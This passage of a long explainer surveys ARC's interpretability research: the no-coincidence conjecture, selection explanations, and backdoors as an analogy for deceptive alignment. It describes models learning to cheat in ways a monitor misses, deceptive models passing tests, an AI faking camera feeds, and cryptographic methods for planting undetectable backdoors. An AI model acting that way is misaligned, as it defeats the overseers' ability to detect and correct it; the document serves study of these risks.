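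Deciding whether a circuit has P is at least as hard as any question in coNP. Given any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone if D returns 1 on its first n bits, and flips them otherwise. An input that ends in n zeros produces a hit exactly when D returns 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when D never returns 1. If V never accepted a circuit without P, its advice strings would be short certificates that D never returns 1, and NP would equal coNP.

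The 1% leeway makes V's task much easier. According to Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, V only has to detect some sign that the circuit departs from randomness in a way that could give it P. For example, V could immediately accept any circuit whose proportions of gates are far from the usual ones. This is the main reason ARC can believe the conjecture while rejecting NP = coNP.

Neyman nevertheless thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and so impossible to prove from them. A proof would have to rule out that some enormous circuit has P by luck. That is overwhelmingly unlikely, but he doesn't expect anyone to prove that it never happens. He does think researchers could find a particular verifier that very probably works.

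The conjecture would also be hard to refute. If NP equalled coNP, every circuit with property P would have a certificate and the conjecture would be true, so refuting it would also prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that the complexity class P differs from NP. Presenting a family of large circuits that provably have property P for no reason wouldn't work either, because the proof could itself serve as the advice, as one commenter on Neyman's post observed. A reply pointed out that an indirect argument could still show that exceptions exist without identifying any. The conjecture makes ARC's belief precise, but we're unlikely to learn soon whether the belief is correct.

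### Stronger versions and neural networks

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Glauber De Bona (2025) investigated whether the figure of 99%, which looks arbitrary, could be raised. Suppose V satisfies the conjecture but wrongly accepts 1% of the circuits that lack P, which we can call false alarms. Because questions about P are as hard as any in coNP, a fast procedure can translate each circuit C into another circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false alarm. A stricter test then accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C). If C has P, it isn't a false alarm, so f(C) also has P and V accepts both. If C is a false alarm, f(C) lacks P, so V may reject f(C).

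The argument needs an extra assumption, which De Bona calls Reduction-Regularity. It implies that at least some fixed share of the remaining false alarms fail each test after the first. If the share is 10%, 44 rounds reduce the error from 1% to below 0.01%. However, the limits on V's running time and on the length of the advice might grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. De Bona considers the assumption reasonable but recognizes that it could fail if the translated circuits all share whatever feature caused V's error the first time.

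De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, and suggests that the stronger version should lower people's confidence in the original. Hilton disagreed. He found the stronger version plausible, given how much the cost is allowed to grow, and didn't see why Reduction-Regularity should hold. The result makes it harder to defend the conjecture by pointing to the 1%, but only for people who accept Reduction-Regularity.

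Another limitation is that reversible circuits look nothing like the neural networks ARC cares about. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked when a network with random weights behaves like a random function. The answer depends on the activation function, the curve that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. In very wide networks, outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as depth increases if and only if the curve averages to zero over normally distributed inputs.

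The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, fails this test because its average is about 0.4. In a deep random ReLU network, the correlation between the responses to two unrelated inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, then to 0.49 and 0.60, and eventually approaches 1. The network then responds to all inputs in nearly the same way, which is the flaw that made ARC's first circuits fail. Subtracting 0.4 from the function fixes this. Another common activation function, tanh, already has an average of zero.

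Dunbar and Aaronson then restate the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. In their version, a network has property P if none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. This version seems to contain a slip. There are also 2^n possible patterns of signs in the output, so on average exactly one input gives the all-negative pattern. If the outputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have no such input. P would then be quite common, and V couldn't accept every network that has it while rejecting 99% of all networks. Restricting P to half of the outputs would fix this, because the expected number of such inputs would be 2^(n/2), and having none would again be an outrageous coincidence.

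Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They write that if ARC's version is false, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect them inside AI models. That conclusion goes too far, because ARC's version would be false even if the exceptions were extremely rare. As of December 2026 there seems to be no published proof or refutation of either version, and ARC has not worked directly on its version for some time.

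### Doubts about the principle

The existence claim is unlikely to be proved or disproved, so the case for it rests mostly on experience. Christiano notes in *Returning to ARC* that most working mathematicians and physicists hold some form of it, and that physicists keep assigning graduate students to an unexplained phenomenon until it makes sense. Winer's version is that if an estimation method that works for random networks is many standard deviations off for a particular network, there must be a structural reason. He accepts that quick estimates can be wrong, but claims that a more sophisticated argument would explain each failure. A sceptic could reply that this is too easy to defend, since one can always say that nobody has found the argument yet.

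David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, finds the principle dubious but not absurd. While he was at ARC, the team went through many famous theorems and conjectures and found that most had a reason about as simple as their statement. For example, there is a short reason behind the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If primes near a large number occur more or less independently, the expected number of such pairs grows without limit.

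Two other cases were less clear. One was the solution to the Basel problem, that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... adds up to π²/6. The other was Jacobi's four-square theorem, which says that the number of ways to write a positive whole number as a sum of four squares is 8 times the sum of its divisors that are not multiples of 4. For 3 this gives 8 × (1 + 3) = 32. Both theorems have proofs, but Matolcsi wasn't convinced that even the simplest explanation of either was as simple as the statement. Nobody could settle the matter, because there is no formal language for writing such explanations and measuring their length. Mathematicians have long used informal arguments of this kind without creating one, and Matolcsi thinks that doing so would be revolutionary.

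His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places, such as

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Apart from sizes 1 and 2, such a grid can exist only if its size is a multiple of 4. *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture* states the conjecture that one exists for every multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's team could not find a simple reason for it.

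A quick estimate that treats pairs of rows as independent suggests that large Hadamard matrices shouldn't exist. Two random rows of length 668 agree in exactly half of their places about 3% of the time. A grid of that size has 222,778 pairs of rows, so the estimated probability that every pair does so is about 10^-336,000. There are only about 10^134,000 grids, far too few to expect even one Hadamard matrix. The pairs are actually dependent, and for many sizes mathematicians have constructions that exploit this, using symmetry or the arithmetic of primes. Each construction explains why the matrices exist at the sizes it covers, but nobody has found a reason that covers every multiple of 4.

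For a long time, 668 was the smallest size for which nobody knew of a Hadamard matrix. In August 2026 Alpöge announced one, found with two collaborators and Claude, along with matrices for all the other missing sizes up to 2,000 (*New Hadamard matrices*, 2026). This makes ARC's position slightly more uncomfortable. Matolcsi had pointed out that ARC was committed to believing either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. The new matrices rule out the most obvious places to look for a counterexample without providing a general explanation. They don't refute ARC's position, though, because a simple explanation can be hard to find. The reason for Chebyshev's bias is short, but finding it took a good understanding of how primes are distributed.

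A commenter on Neyman's post raised a broader objection, arguing that mathematicians see reasons everywhere because they study attractive objects like π, and that most true statements aren't about such objects. If an arbitrary simple program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, the best explanation may be that someone ran it and it stopped.

Hilton replied that such facts are usually not surprising enough to need a reason. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1% of the time. Ten bits can specify 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten of them should occur by luck. In a famous example, six 9s in a row begin at the 762nd decimal place of π. The chance of that particular run appearing so early is less than 1 in 1,000, but people have looked for thousands of patterns in π, and some of them were bound to turn up. Hilton reads the principle as applying only when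 coincidences are much more frequent than luck would allow, or when a single coincidence is far less likely than the length of its description can account for. ARC chose property P to meet this standard, since for large n one wouldn't expect any circuit to have it by luck.

This answers the objection about arbitrary programs, but not a related one from the same commenter, who drew on Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that any formal system of proof leaves some true statements unprovable and can prove others only at enormous length. A formal system for heuristic arguments might likewise be unable to explain some truths, which would then look like coincidences without a reason. ARC responds that V doesn't have to treat its advice as a proof and only has to tell circuits that might have P from random ones. This requirement is much weaker, but the conjecture leaves open whether it is weak enough.

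### From circuits to trained networks

The surprising fact about a trained network is usually its low loss, which could not play the role of P because a verifier can check average loss by sampling, as it could in ARC's first version, and would need no explanation. So even a proof of the conjecture would support ARC's view of neural networks only by analogy. A refutation would not be decisive either, because the exceptions might be circuits that no training run would produce. Neyman writes that a refutation might still cause ARC to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

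The conjecture covers every circuit with property P, however it came about, including circuits that someone has deliberately obfuscated. If the original circuit had a short reason for P, that reason and a record of the obfuscation can serve as the advice. The conjecture concerns only whether such advice exists, so V must be able to check it but need not be able to find it.

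## When selection or training data is enough of an explanation

A developer may explain a network's odd behaviour by saying that training selected it or that it was in the data. Both explanations cite the network's history and leave out how the network works, but sometimes there is nothing more to know. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges explanations by the predictions they allow. By that standard, a piece of the history is enough when an algorithm can calculate the behaviour from it and looking inside the network would add only patternless detail.

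### The luckiest of many candidates

*Competing with sampling*, by the Alignment Research Center, describes a training procedure that checks many random settings of the weights until it finds one whose average output is much higher than its structure would suggest. The only explanation for the excess is that the procedure tried many settings and kept an extreme one.

A hypothetical example shows how much selection can explain. Suppose each candidate is a random yes/no function on 1,024 inputs, with each answer fixed by a coin toss. The number of yeses averages 512, with a standard deviation of 16, or about 1.6 percentage points. A single candidate will rarely be more than 5 points away from 50%. But among a million candidates, the one with the most yeses will typically be 4.9 standard deviations above the average, or about 57.6%.

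The winner's 57.6% rate of yes answers would look like a one-in-a-million coincidence to someone who didn't know about the other candidates. Knowing about them is enough to predict the rate without running the function, usually to within half a point, whereas an estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about four points. Selection fully explains the 57.6%, but it doesn't explain whether the function returns yes on a particular input. That depends only on how the coin fell, so the only way to find out is to check that input.

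We can calculate the limit of this kind of explanation. Picking the best of a million candidates accounts for about 20 bits of luck, because a million is about 2^20. With 1,024 inputs, even the best of a trillion candidates would return yes on only about 61% of them. Reaching 90% would take at least 2^544 candidates, a number with 164 digits. If a function presented as the best of a million returns yes on 90% of inputs, luck can't be the reason, and there must be some mechanism to find. With a million inputs instead of 1,024, the luckiest of a million candidates would reach only about 50.2%.

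An explainer that tracks the search can detect that the winner was lucky, but it has no short proof. To check, the estimator would have to repeat the search or run the winner on a large share of its inputs, and it doesn't have time for either. The advice can only state that the network is an extreme case, which the estimator must accept without checking. ARC allows such unverifiable advice when the explainer runs alongside training, because that version of its principle already requires estimates to be accurate on average over training runs. Under ARC's rule, advice should include randomness that the training process caused and leave out randomness that arose by accident. In ARC's earlier example, a circuit returned 1 on 49% of 1,024 combinations by chance, so the advice left that figure out. If someone had chosen the circuit for its low average, the advice would have to mention the choice.

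The alternative is to give the estimator enough time to detect bad luck without relying on the advice. Weights that take k bits to write down have 2^k possible settings, and the most extreme of 2^k random functions is off by a number of standard deviations proportional to √k. Reducing the error by that factor takes k times as many runs. For a network with a trillion weights, the time limit would grow at least a trillionfold, which *Competing with sampling* describes as unlikely to be feasible. Trusting the advice takes far less time and is reasonable for a developer who runs the explainer, but it would give an outside auditor little to check.

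### Why the children in the room can read

Philosophers of biology have long argued about what selection explains. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why every child in the room can read, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. To explain that, we would need to know about Sam's parents and teachers, and he would read just as well if the school had turned him away. Sober held that natural selection works like the admission rule. It explains why a population consists of individuals with some trait, but not why any one of them has it.

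As with Sam, selection explains why we are looking at the luckiest function, but it was the coin tosses that made the function return yes so often. Nothing further explains how the coins landed, so "it was selected" is a complete answer about the function. It is an incomplete answer about Sam, because Sam's ability to read can be explained further.

Karen Neander replied to Sober in 1988 that a school admits children once and takes them as they are, while natural selection is cumulative. An eye evolves through many improvements, and by making the early ones common, selection makes it far more likely that some later individual will acquire the next. On this view, selection helps to explain how complex traits arise as well as how they spread. Neander and Sober later disagreed about whether selection also explains why a particular individual has its traits.

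Gradient descent is cumulative in Neander's sense, since each step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced. For the yes/no functions, a cumulative process could start with one random function and repeatedly pick an input at random, flipping its answer only if that adds a yes. The function would reach 90% yes answers after about 1,650 trials, whereas one-off selection would need 2^544 candidates.

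The history still predicts the result here. After t trials, the expected share of inputs with the answer no is ½ · e^(−t/1024), which falls to 10% at about t = 1,650. The formula is simple because each trial affects a single input and all inputs are alike. In a neural network, one weight can affect the output on every input, and nobody knows a comparable formula for predicting behaviour from the number of updates. Selection for low loss can explain why a language model contains some mechanism for adding numbers, much as natural selection explains why eyes contain lenses. But predicting which sums the model will get wrong requires knowing the mechanism, just as predicting which objects will look blurred requires optics.

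### AlphaZero's short recipe

A training history can determine all of a network's weights without making its behavior easy to predict. In Winer's example, a short training program and a random seed determine every weight in AlphaZero, a network that plays board games. Rerunning that program would reproduce the weights but would not show how often AlphaZero wins after losing its queen.

ARC looks for something more useful, starting from *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million zeros have very low complexity, while a million coin tosses have a complexity of about a million bits. Any unusual property makes a string easier to describe. For example, only about one in a million of the yes/no functions reaches 57.6%, so a program can specify one of them in about 20 fewer bits than the usual 1,024. That saving equals the 20 bits of luck from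 choosing among a million candidates.

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure structure, though, since coin tosses get the highest score and there is nothing in them to understand. A related measure, *sophistication*, separates the pattern from the noise. Informally, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set of strings in which the given string is a typical member. For coin tosses, the set is all strings of that length, which takes one line to specify. A million-bit string with 900,000 ones in random places needs a program of about 469,000 bits to print it exactly, but its sophistication is tiny, because "all million-bit strings with 900,000 ones" describes its only pattern.

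Winer likes this idea because it could turn a hard problem into one that ARC has partly solved. ARC has estimators that work well on typical random networks. A trained network is very different from a typical random network, but it might be typical of some other distribution. If the advice specified that distribution, ARC could use an estimator built for its typical members.

Without a time limit, however, AlphaZero also has low sophistication, because it is a typical member of the set of networks that this training program produces from different seeds, and that set has a short description. But this only restates formally that training produced AlphaZero. Winer therefore uses versions of both measures that count only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps. If the limit is shorter than the training run, the training program no longer qualifies, and the shortest program that does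 may have to contain some of what AlphaZero learned in training.

Lowering the limit on running time in stages gives the series of programs that Winer suggests as advice, each longer and faster than the last. Similarly, a few lines of code can find primes slowly by testing every possible divisor. A longer program with cleverer methods finds them faster, and a printed table is longest but lets you simply look them up. For AlphaZero, the recipe and seed are at one end of the series and the finished weights are at the other. Nobody has yet shown what the programs in between would contain. They might describe general facts about chess positions that took a long time to learn in training.

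### Traits that spread in reinforcement learning

AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. Developers of language models now use it heavily after the initial training on text. Selection is a natural explanation for what this kind of training produces, and several papers from late 2026 make that explanation quantitative.

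Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible responses as a population and each training update as a new generation. Let s be the amount of some trait in a response, T the average of s over all responses, and ω the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Then the change in T is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs],

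which biologists know as the Price equation. The covariance Cov(ω, s) is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The other term averages any change in the trait score of a given response, and it is zero for traits that anyone can read off the response itself.

Suppose 40% of a model's responses flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of each flattering response by 1.15 and of every other response by 0.9. The share of flattering responses rises to 46%. This increase of 0.06 equals the covariance between whether a response flatters and its multiplier. The reward may not have depended on flattery at all if flattering responses scored well for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

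They tested the Price equation on a small language model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% of the time, then tested the models with wrong hints. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The equation's running total closely matched the measured change.

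That match is less impressive than it sounds, because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms and holds for any update, whatever caused it. Computing ω also requires the updated model, so the method accounts for a change only after it has happened. The selection explanation is still convincing. Following hints went along with correct answers, so training made it more common. But the equation doesn't show how the model follows a hint. The model might work out its own answer and then discard it, or it might skip the arithmetic, and these mechanisms could lead to different answers when the hint is not among the options.

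Penalties for bad behaviour can leave a similar gap. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) studied settings where a model lost reward whenever a monitor flagged its response as cheating. The monitor made systematic errors, and the models learned to cheat in ways that it didn't detect.

Selection explains well why the model shifted toward cheating that went undetected. The penalty applied only to cheating that the monitor caught, so anyone who knew what the monitor missed could have predicted the result. Selection doesn't explain what now happens inside the model when it cheats. The model may recognize that it is cheating and disguise it, or it may have learned the unpunished methods without recognizing them as cheating. A probe of its internal activity might detect the cheating in the first case but miss it in the second.

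Cloud's remedy uses the training history to control which weights learn the cheating. When the monitor flags a response, the resulting update can change only a separate set of added weights, which the developer later deletes. In models with up to 8 billion weights, this reduced or stopped the cheating and preserved the gains on the intended task. A record of these updates shows which weights the behaviour depends on, so it explains more than "training selected it" does, but it doesn't show how those weights produce the behaviour.

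Researchers can also use selection explanations to forecast the results of training runs that nobody has tried. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is plausible because if 10,000 updates are split evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can benefit from about 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, the same trick can benefit from only about ten. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 10,000 in either case.

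*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, reaches the same hypothesis, that enough variety makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. In the toy model, the variety required follows roughly a power law in the initial rarity. Such results could help a developer choose training environments, because that choice depends on how common a trait is likely to become. But estimating the risk from a particular model requires knowing how it represents its grader and what it would do if it concluded that nobody was grading it, which these results don't show.

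### "Obama" after "Barack"

The other historical answer is that the behaviour was in the data. In Matolcsi's example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The training text usually had "Obama" after "Barack", and an explanation of the network can take this as given. ARC calls such a fact an empirical regularity. The explanation doesn't have to trace it back to the 2008 election, the conditions that led to the election, and so on to the Big Bang, because none of that is inside the network.

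Someone might accept "the model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact in the same way, because the training data contains many examples of good behaviour and the model behaves well in every test. That would defeat the purpose of ARC's research, since a deceptive model would also behave well in every test. Matolcsi saw no clear place to draw the line between the two cases, and he came to suspect that ARC's project was most likely to fail on this problem.

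The line also matters for ARC's ban on extrapolation. Nobody can calculate how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so researchers have to measure it from samples. Winer defends this by arguing that training has optimized the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the outside world that way, except in cases of data poisoning, where someone plants misleading examples. Researchers may therefore use samples to learn about the source of the data, provided that they analyze the model mechanistically.

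Sample data and a network's structure can be used together to estimate its average output. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve of known width, centred near zero, and the network returns 1 for every input above zero and 0 otherwise. With 100 sample inputs, we could run the network on each and average the results, which gives a typical error of about 5 percentage points. Or we could use the samples only to estimate the centre of the curve, then calculate from the network's structure how much of the curve it maps to 1, which reduces the typical error to about 4 points. The gain is modest, but the second method extrapolates only about the inputs, not about the network.

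Winer's division is harder to apply when a model generates its own training data, as in reinforcement learning. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since all its training games came from playing itself. Everything it learned about chess follows from the rules, the algorithm and the random seed, so none of it is a brute fact about the outside world.

ARC's newer aim of explaining everything in a purely computational system rests on a similar distinction. Its earlier plan was to accept the value of a chess queen without explanation. Christiano conceded to Matolcsi that this was worrying, because ARC would have had no reason to refuse to accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. Under the newer aim, ARC should be able to calculate how much less likely a network is to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out games. If it fails, it can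 no longer treat the effect of losing the queen as an empirical regularity that needs no explanation.

Christiano judges facts about real data by their simplicity. A model can store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" in a tiny fraction of its weights, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Good behaviour would be a fact about the data if the source discarded every example on which this particular model would misbehave, but no sensible learning method would adopt such an elaborate hypothesis. ARC wants a huge collection of simple facts from which it can calculate the model's performance. But if a network learned the outputs of a random function, the shortest explanation of what it learned is the list of inputs and outputs, as it was for the coin tosses.

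This deals well with the two examples, but they are far apart, and intermediate ones will be harder. For instance, a model's tendency to agree with confident users might copy a pattern in the training text, or it might depend on an internal estimate of what each user wants to hear. Christiano accepts that separating knowledge of the data from computational machinery still takes real work, and expects ARC to be able to test its approach soon after it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi had feared that this order of work would avoid the questions that worried him most. A member of ARC granted in reply that no realistic safety application can avoid empirical regularities, because any realistic model learns from real data, but he still thought these regularities would be easier to handle once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

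### How to divide the effort

Even if everyone agreed on which facts need an explanation, a search with limited compute would have to prioritize among them. ARC calls this capacity allocation. In the plan Matolcsi described in 2025, a scoring rule would reward explanations of important things, so that the search would first find the pieces that were most important and took the least compute to find. The plan was safe only if the search reached everything that could hide deception before it ran out of compute.

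That would take a special language for explanations. Stating that "Obama" follows "Barack" would have to take almost no space, like stating an axiom. If a model behaved well in tests only for strategic reasons, the language would have to make it easy to split the explanation into two claims: the model wants power, and good behaviour in tests helps it to get power. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for such a language. ARC also couldn't solve the problem by explaining only the model's reasoning and ignoring its knowledge of the world. The two are hard to separate, and the reasoning probably contains many regularities whose causes the model doesn't know, just as people don't know the causes of many regularities in their own psychology.

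Timing adds to the difficulty, because developers probably still use most training compute on predicting the next word, before anyone knows which behaviours will matter. An explanation built up during this phase would have to be general enough to adapt later to any behaviour of interest. Matolcsi thought this possible in theory, since the model itself acquires general abilities that later training can adapt, but he found the prospect daunting.

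ARC also considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector, a slow but trustworthy program that checks whether a proposed action would be disastrous. Tracing the detector's output back to the parts of the model that influence it would let researchers concentrate on those parts, but ARC had no method for the tracing.

One commenter was more hopeful, because gradient descent solves the same problem without explicit rules. A language model memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack", but doesn't memorize separately that each kind of fruit falls. A search for explanations with a similar scoring rule might make the same choices. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because gradient descent only has to store what lowers the loss. It may leave a tendency to scheme in place because the tendency barely affects performance. The search for explanations would still have to find that tendency reliably, without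 spending effort on the countless other things that barely affect performance.

In 2026, Christiano abandoned the choice, since ARC now wants a single explanation of all the structure that a network has learned. He sees an allocation problem only in deciding which facts about the outside world to learn, and he proposes learning whatever helps to predict the network's loss. The network learned about the world by lowering that same loss, so this should capture at least everything it could have learned.

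This answers Matolcsi's objection only if the computational part is complete. A tendency to scheme that barely affects the loss would not be among the facts needed to predict the loss. An account of all the network's machinery would still include the tendency, but ARC can't yet produce one. Christiano himself says the new plan moves the difficulty to its earlier steps.

### Explanations that cite a goal

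Many models now depend on things outside their weights. A model that runs code, searches the web or asks people for help succeeds partly because the code interpreter works and the people are competent. ARC's position used to be that an explanation should include as much about these things as the model knows. Matolcsi could not tell whether this would explain the model's actual success or only its belief that it would succeed. Christiano replies that ARC wants to explain the actual success. The explanation includes facts about the environment, such as "the calculator returns the right answer", which ARC would learn with the same flexible methods that train networks.

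Other people and other AI systems are harder to include, because we usually explain what they do by what they want. Matolcsi expects to find food in his local shop because its employees are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. He doesn't know where the food comes from or how it gets there. He calls explanations like this teleological. Like selection explanations, they give the result but leave out how it comes about. In a world full of people and organizations, they are often the only concise way to predict events.

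Explanations based on selection or training data become dangerous when they fit too many different cases. In a thought experiment ARC often uses, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners check on the diamond through cameras. One can explain the picture on the screen by saying that a very capable AI is trying to make the cameras show a diamond. This correctly predicts the picture, but it would do so equally well if the AI had let a thief take the diamond and faked the picture. "The model behaves well because training rewarded good behaviour" has the same defect, since it fits both an honest model and one that behaves well only to pass its tests.

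Banning such explanations only for the AI isn't enough, because the AI might build another AI or hire people to guard the vault. An explanation could then be based on the new guards' goals and again omit whether they protected the diamond or faked the picture. Matolcsi never learned how much of this ARC would allow.

Christiano agrees that the risk is real. If an AI builds another AI, he writes, neither the first AI nor its developers will be sure whether the new system has the right aims. A well-intentioned AI could fail to align its successors, as it could fail at any other hard task. ARC hopes to produce alignment methods that automated researchers can use just as human researchers can, but it doesn't promise to prevent such failures. Christiano sets a stricter standard for explaining the first AI's own planning. Because planning is a computation inside the network, ARC would have to derive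 the plan from how that computation works and could not treat the AI's goal as the whole explanation.

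## Whether training history separates trained networks from obfuscated ones

Deriving a model's plan from its computation requires understanding that computation, and cryptographers have proved that the finished weights are not always enough for this. Their results concern backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that change a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger and otherwise leave its behaviour unchanged. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains the link to AI safety. A deceptively aligned model would also behave normally on almost every input in training, and differently on rare inputs that suggest training is over. Nobody would have planted this behaviour, so in the analogy the training process is the attacker.

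### Backdoors that the finished weights don't reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could deliver a model that passes every test of accuracy but approves any application after a tiny change, such as a different last digit in the amount requested. The company could then charge applicants to learn which change to make.

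Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can add a backdoor to any model so that a customer who can only query it cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. For some simple networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a customer who has all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell a network with a backdoor from a clean one.

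To plant the backdoor, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from, choosing them to contain a hidden pattern. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the company reveals those numbers. An examiner could check every update in the training transcript and find no fault, because the company made every update correctly.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) do something similar for deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their backdoor is a secret change that its owner can make to any input and that barely changes the network's output. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, altering a picture of an ankle boot changed the output less than replacing it with a picture of another ankle boot did. Again, the tampering affects only the source of the first layer's random weights, and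 the data and updates follow the honest procedure.

Even a test with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect this tampering. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, the probability that a test flags a tampered network differs from the probability that it flags a clean one by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million inputs and m = 100, that is about one percentage point. The proof requires a random first layer that training never changes, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whole-number inputs. Training changes the first layer of large language models, so they don't meet these conditions.

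Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly equal outputs, and no efficient algorithm can find such a pair. The transcript of an honest run doesn't help, because nobody used these pairs in making the network. But a layer that maps an enormous number of possible inputs to a few numbers is bound to give some of them nearly equal outputs. The existence of these pairs is therefore no surprise, even if nobody can say what they are, and it isn't a counterexample to ARC's view. The same is true of the prime factors of a random number.

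The tampered networks are more of a problem, because the owner knows a short fact about the network that the ordinary transcript leaves out. A useful record therefore has to include the source of the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them, that the company could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least some of them honest, could generate them together. A short seed would also help if the customer prescribes the procedure that expands it, because the company could then choose only among seeds, and almost certainly none of them would produce numbers with a planted pattern.

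These remedies suit a customer who is buying only computing power. A company that also designs the training is much harder to check. ARC has in mind a developer who trains its own model and draws its own random numbers, and so doesn't have this problem.

### ARC's backdoor game

A customer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still notice when someone uses the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender, who both know a class of functions that return 0 or 1.

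1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

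The defender sees the function's full description and can win half the time by guessing. The random choice of trigger makes it possible to do better. If the attacker chose the trigger, it could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either of them the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one had the backdoor.

How well the defender can do depends on the class's *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. For example, the functions that return 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 for the rest have a VC dimension of 1, because a suitable threshold gives either answer for a single number, but no threshold gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. For neural networks,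 the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability approaching 1 if and only if ε is small compared with 1/(VC dimension). For a VC dimension of 1,000 and functions that disagree on at most one input in a million, their proof puts the best defender's guaranteed chance of winning between 98.5% and 99.95%.

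The winning strategy is to train new functions on small random samples of the given function's outputs, then take a vote of their outputs on the suspicious input. When ε is small, most samples contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the vote usually matches f. If the given function's output differs from the vote, that function is probably f*.

ARC thinks the condition on ε is reasonable for deceptive alignment, because if a deceptive model differed from an honest one more often than that, training would expose the differences and remove them. But ARC doubts the strategy would work. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is still in training, so the trigger isn't random. And if ordinary learning produced a deceptive model once, learning from its answers could well produce another.

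### Defenders with limited time

A realistic defender has limited computing power, which the theory models as a requirement to run in polynomial time. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist. The attacker can change an obfuscated circuit's answer on a single input, and an efficient defender will do only negligibly better than guessing.

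For simpler classes, the defender can sometimes look at how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it arrives at an answer. In a tree of moderate size, a random input usually gets its answer after a few checks, whereas a change that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of a long path. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender can detect an input that triggers such a change by counting the checks, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

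Thomas Read found an example that shows how easily rewriting can defeat a check of this kind. Suppose the original function returns 1 when x3 and x4 are both 1, and the backdoored one also returns 1 on the input 1110. The obvious way to write the second function is

(x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x3 AND x4).

In a version with 100 inputs, the first bracket would contain 99 of them and would equal 1 about once in 2^99 random inputs. A defender could raise the alarm whenever that happened. But the four-input function can also take the form

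(((x1 OR (x2 AND x4)) AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4)) AND x3,

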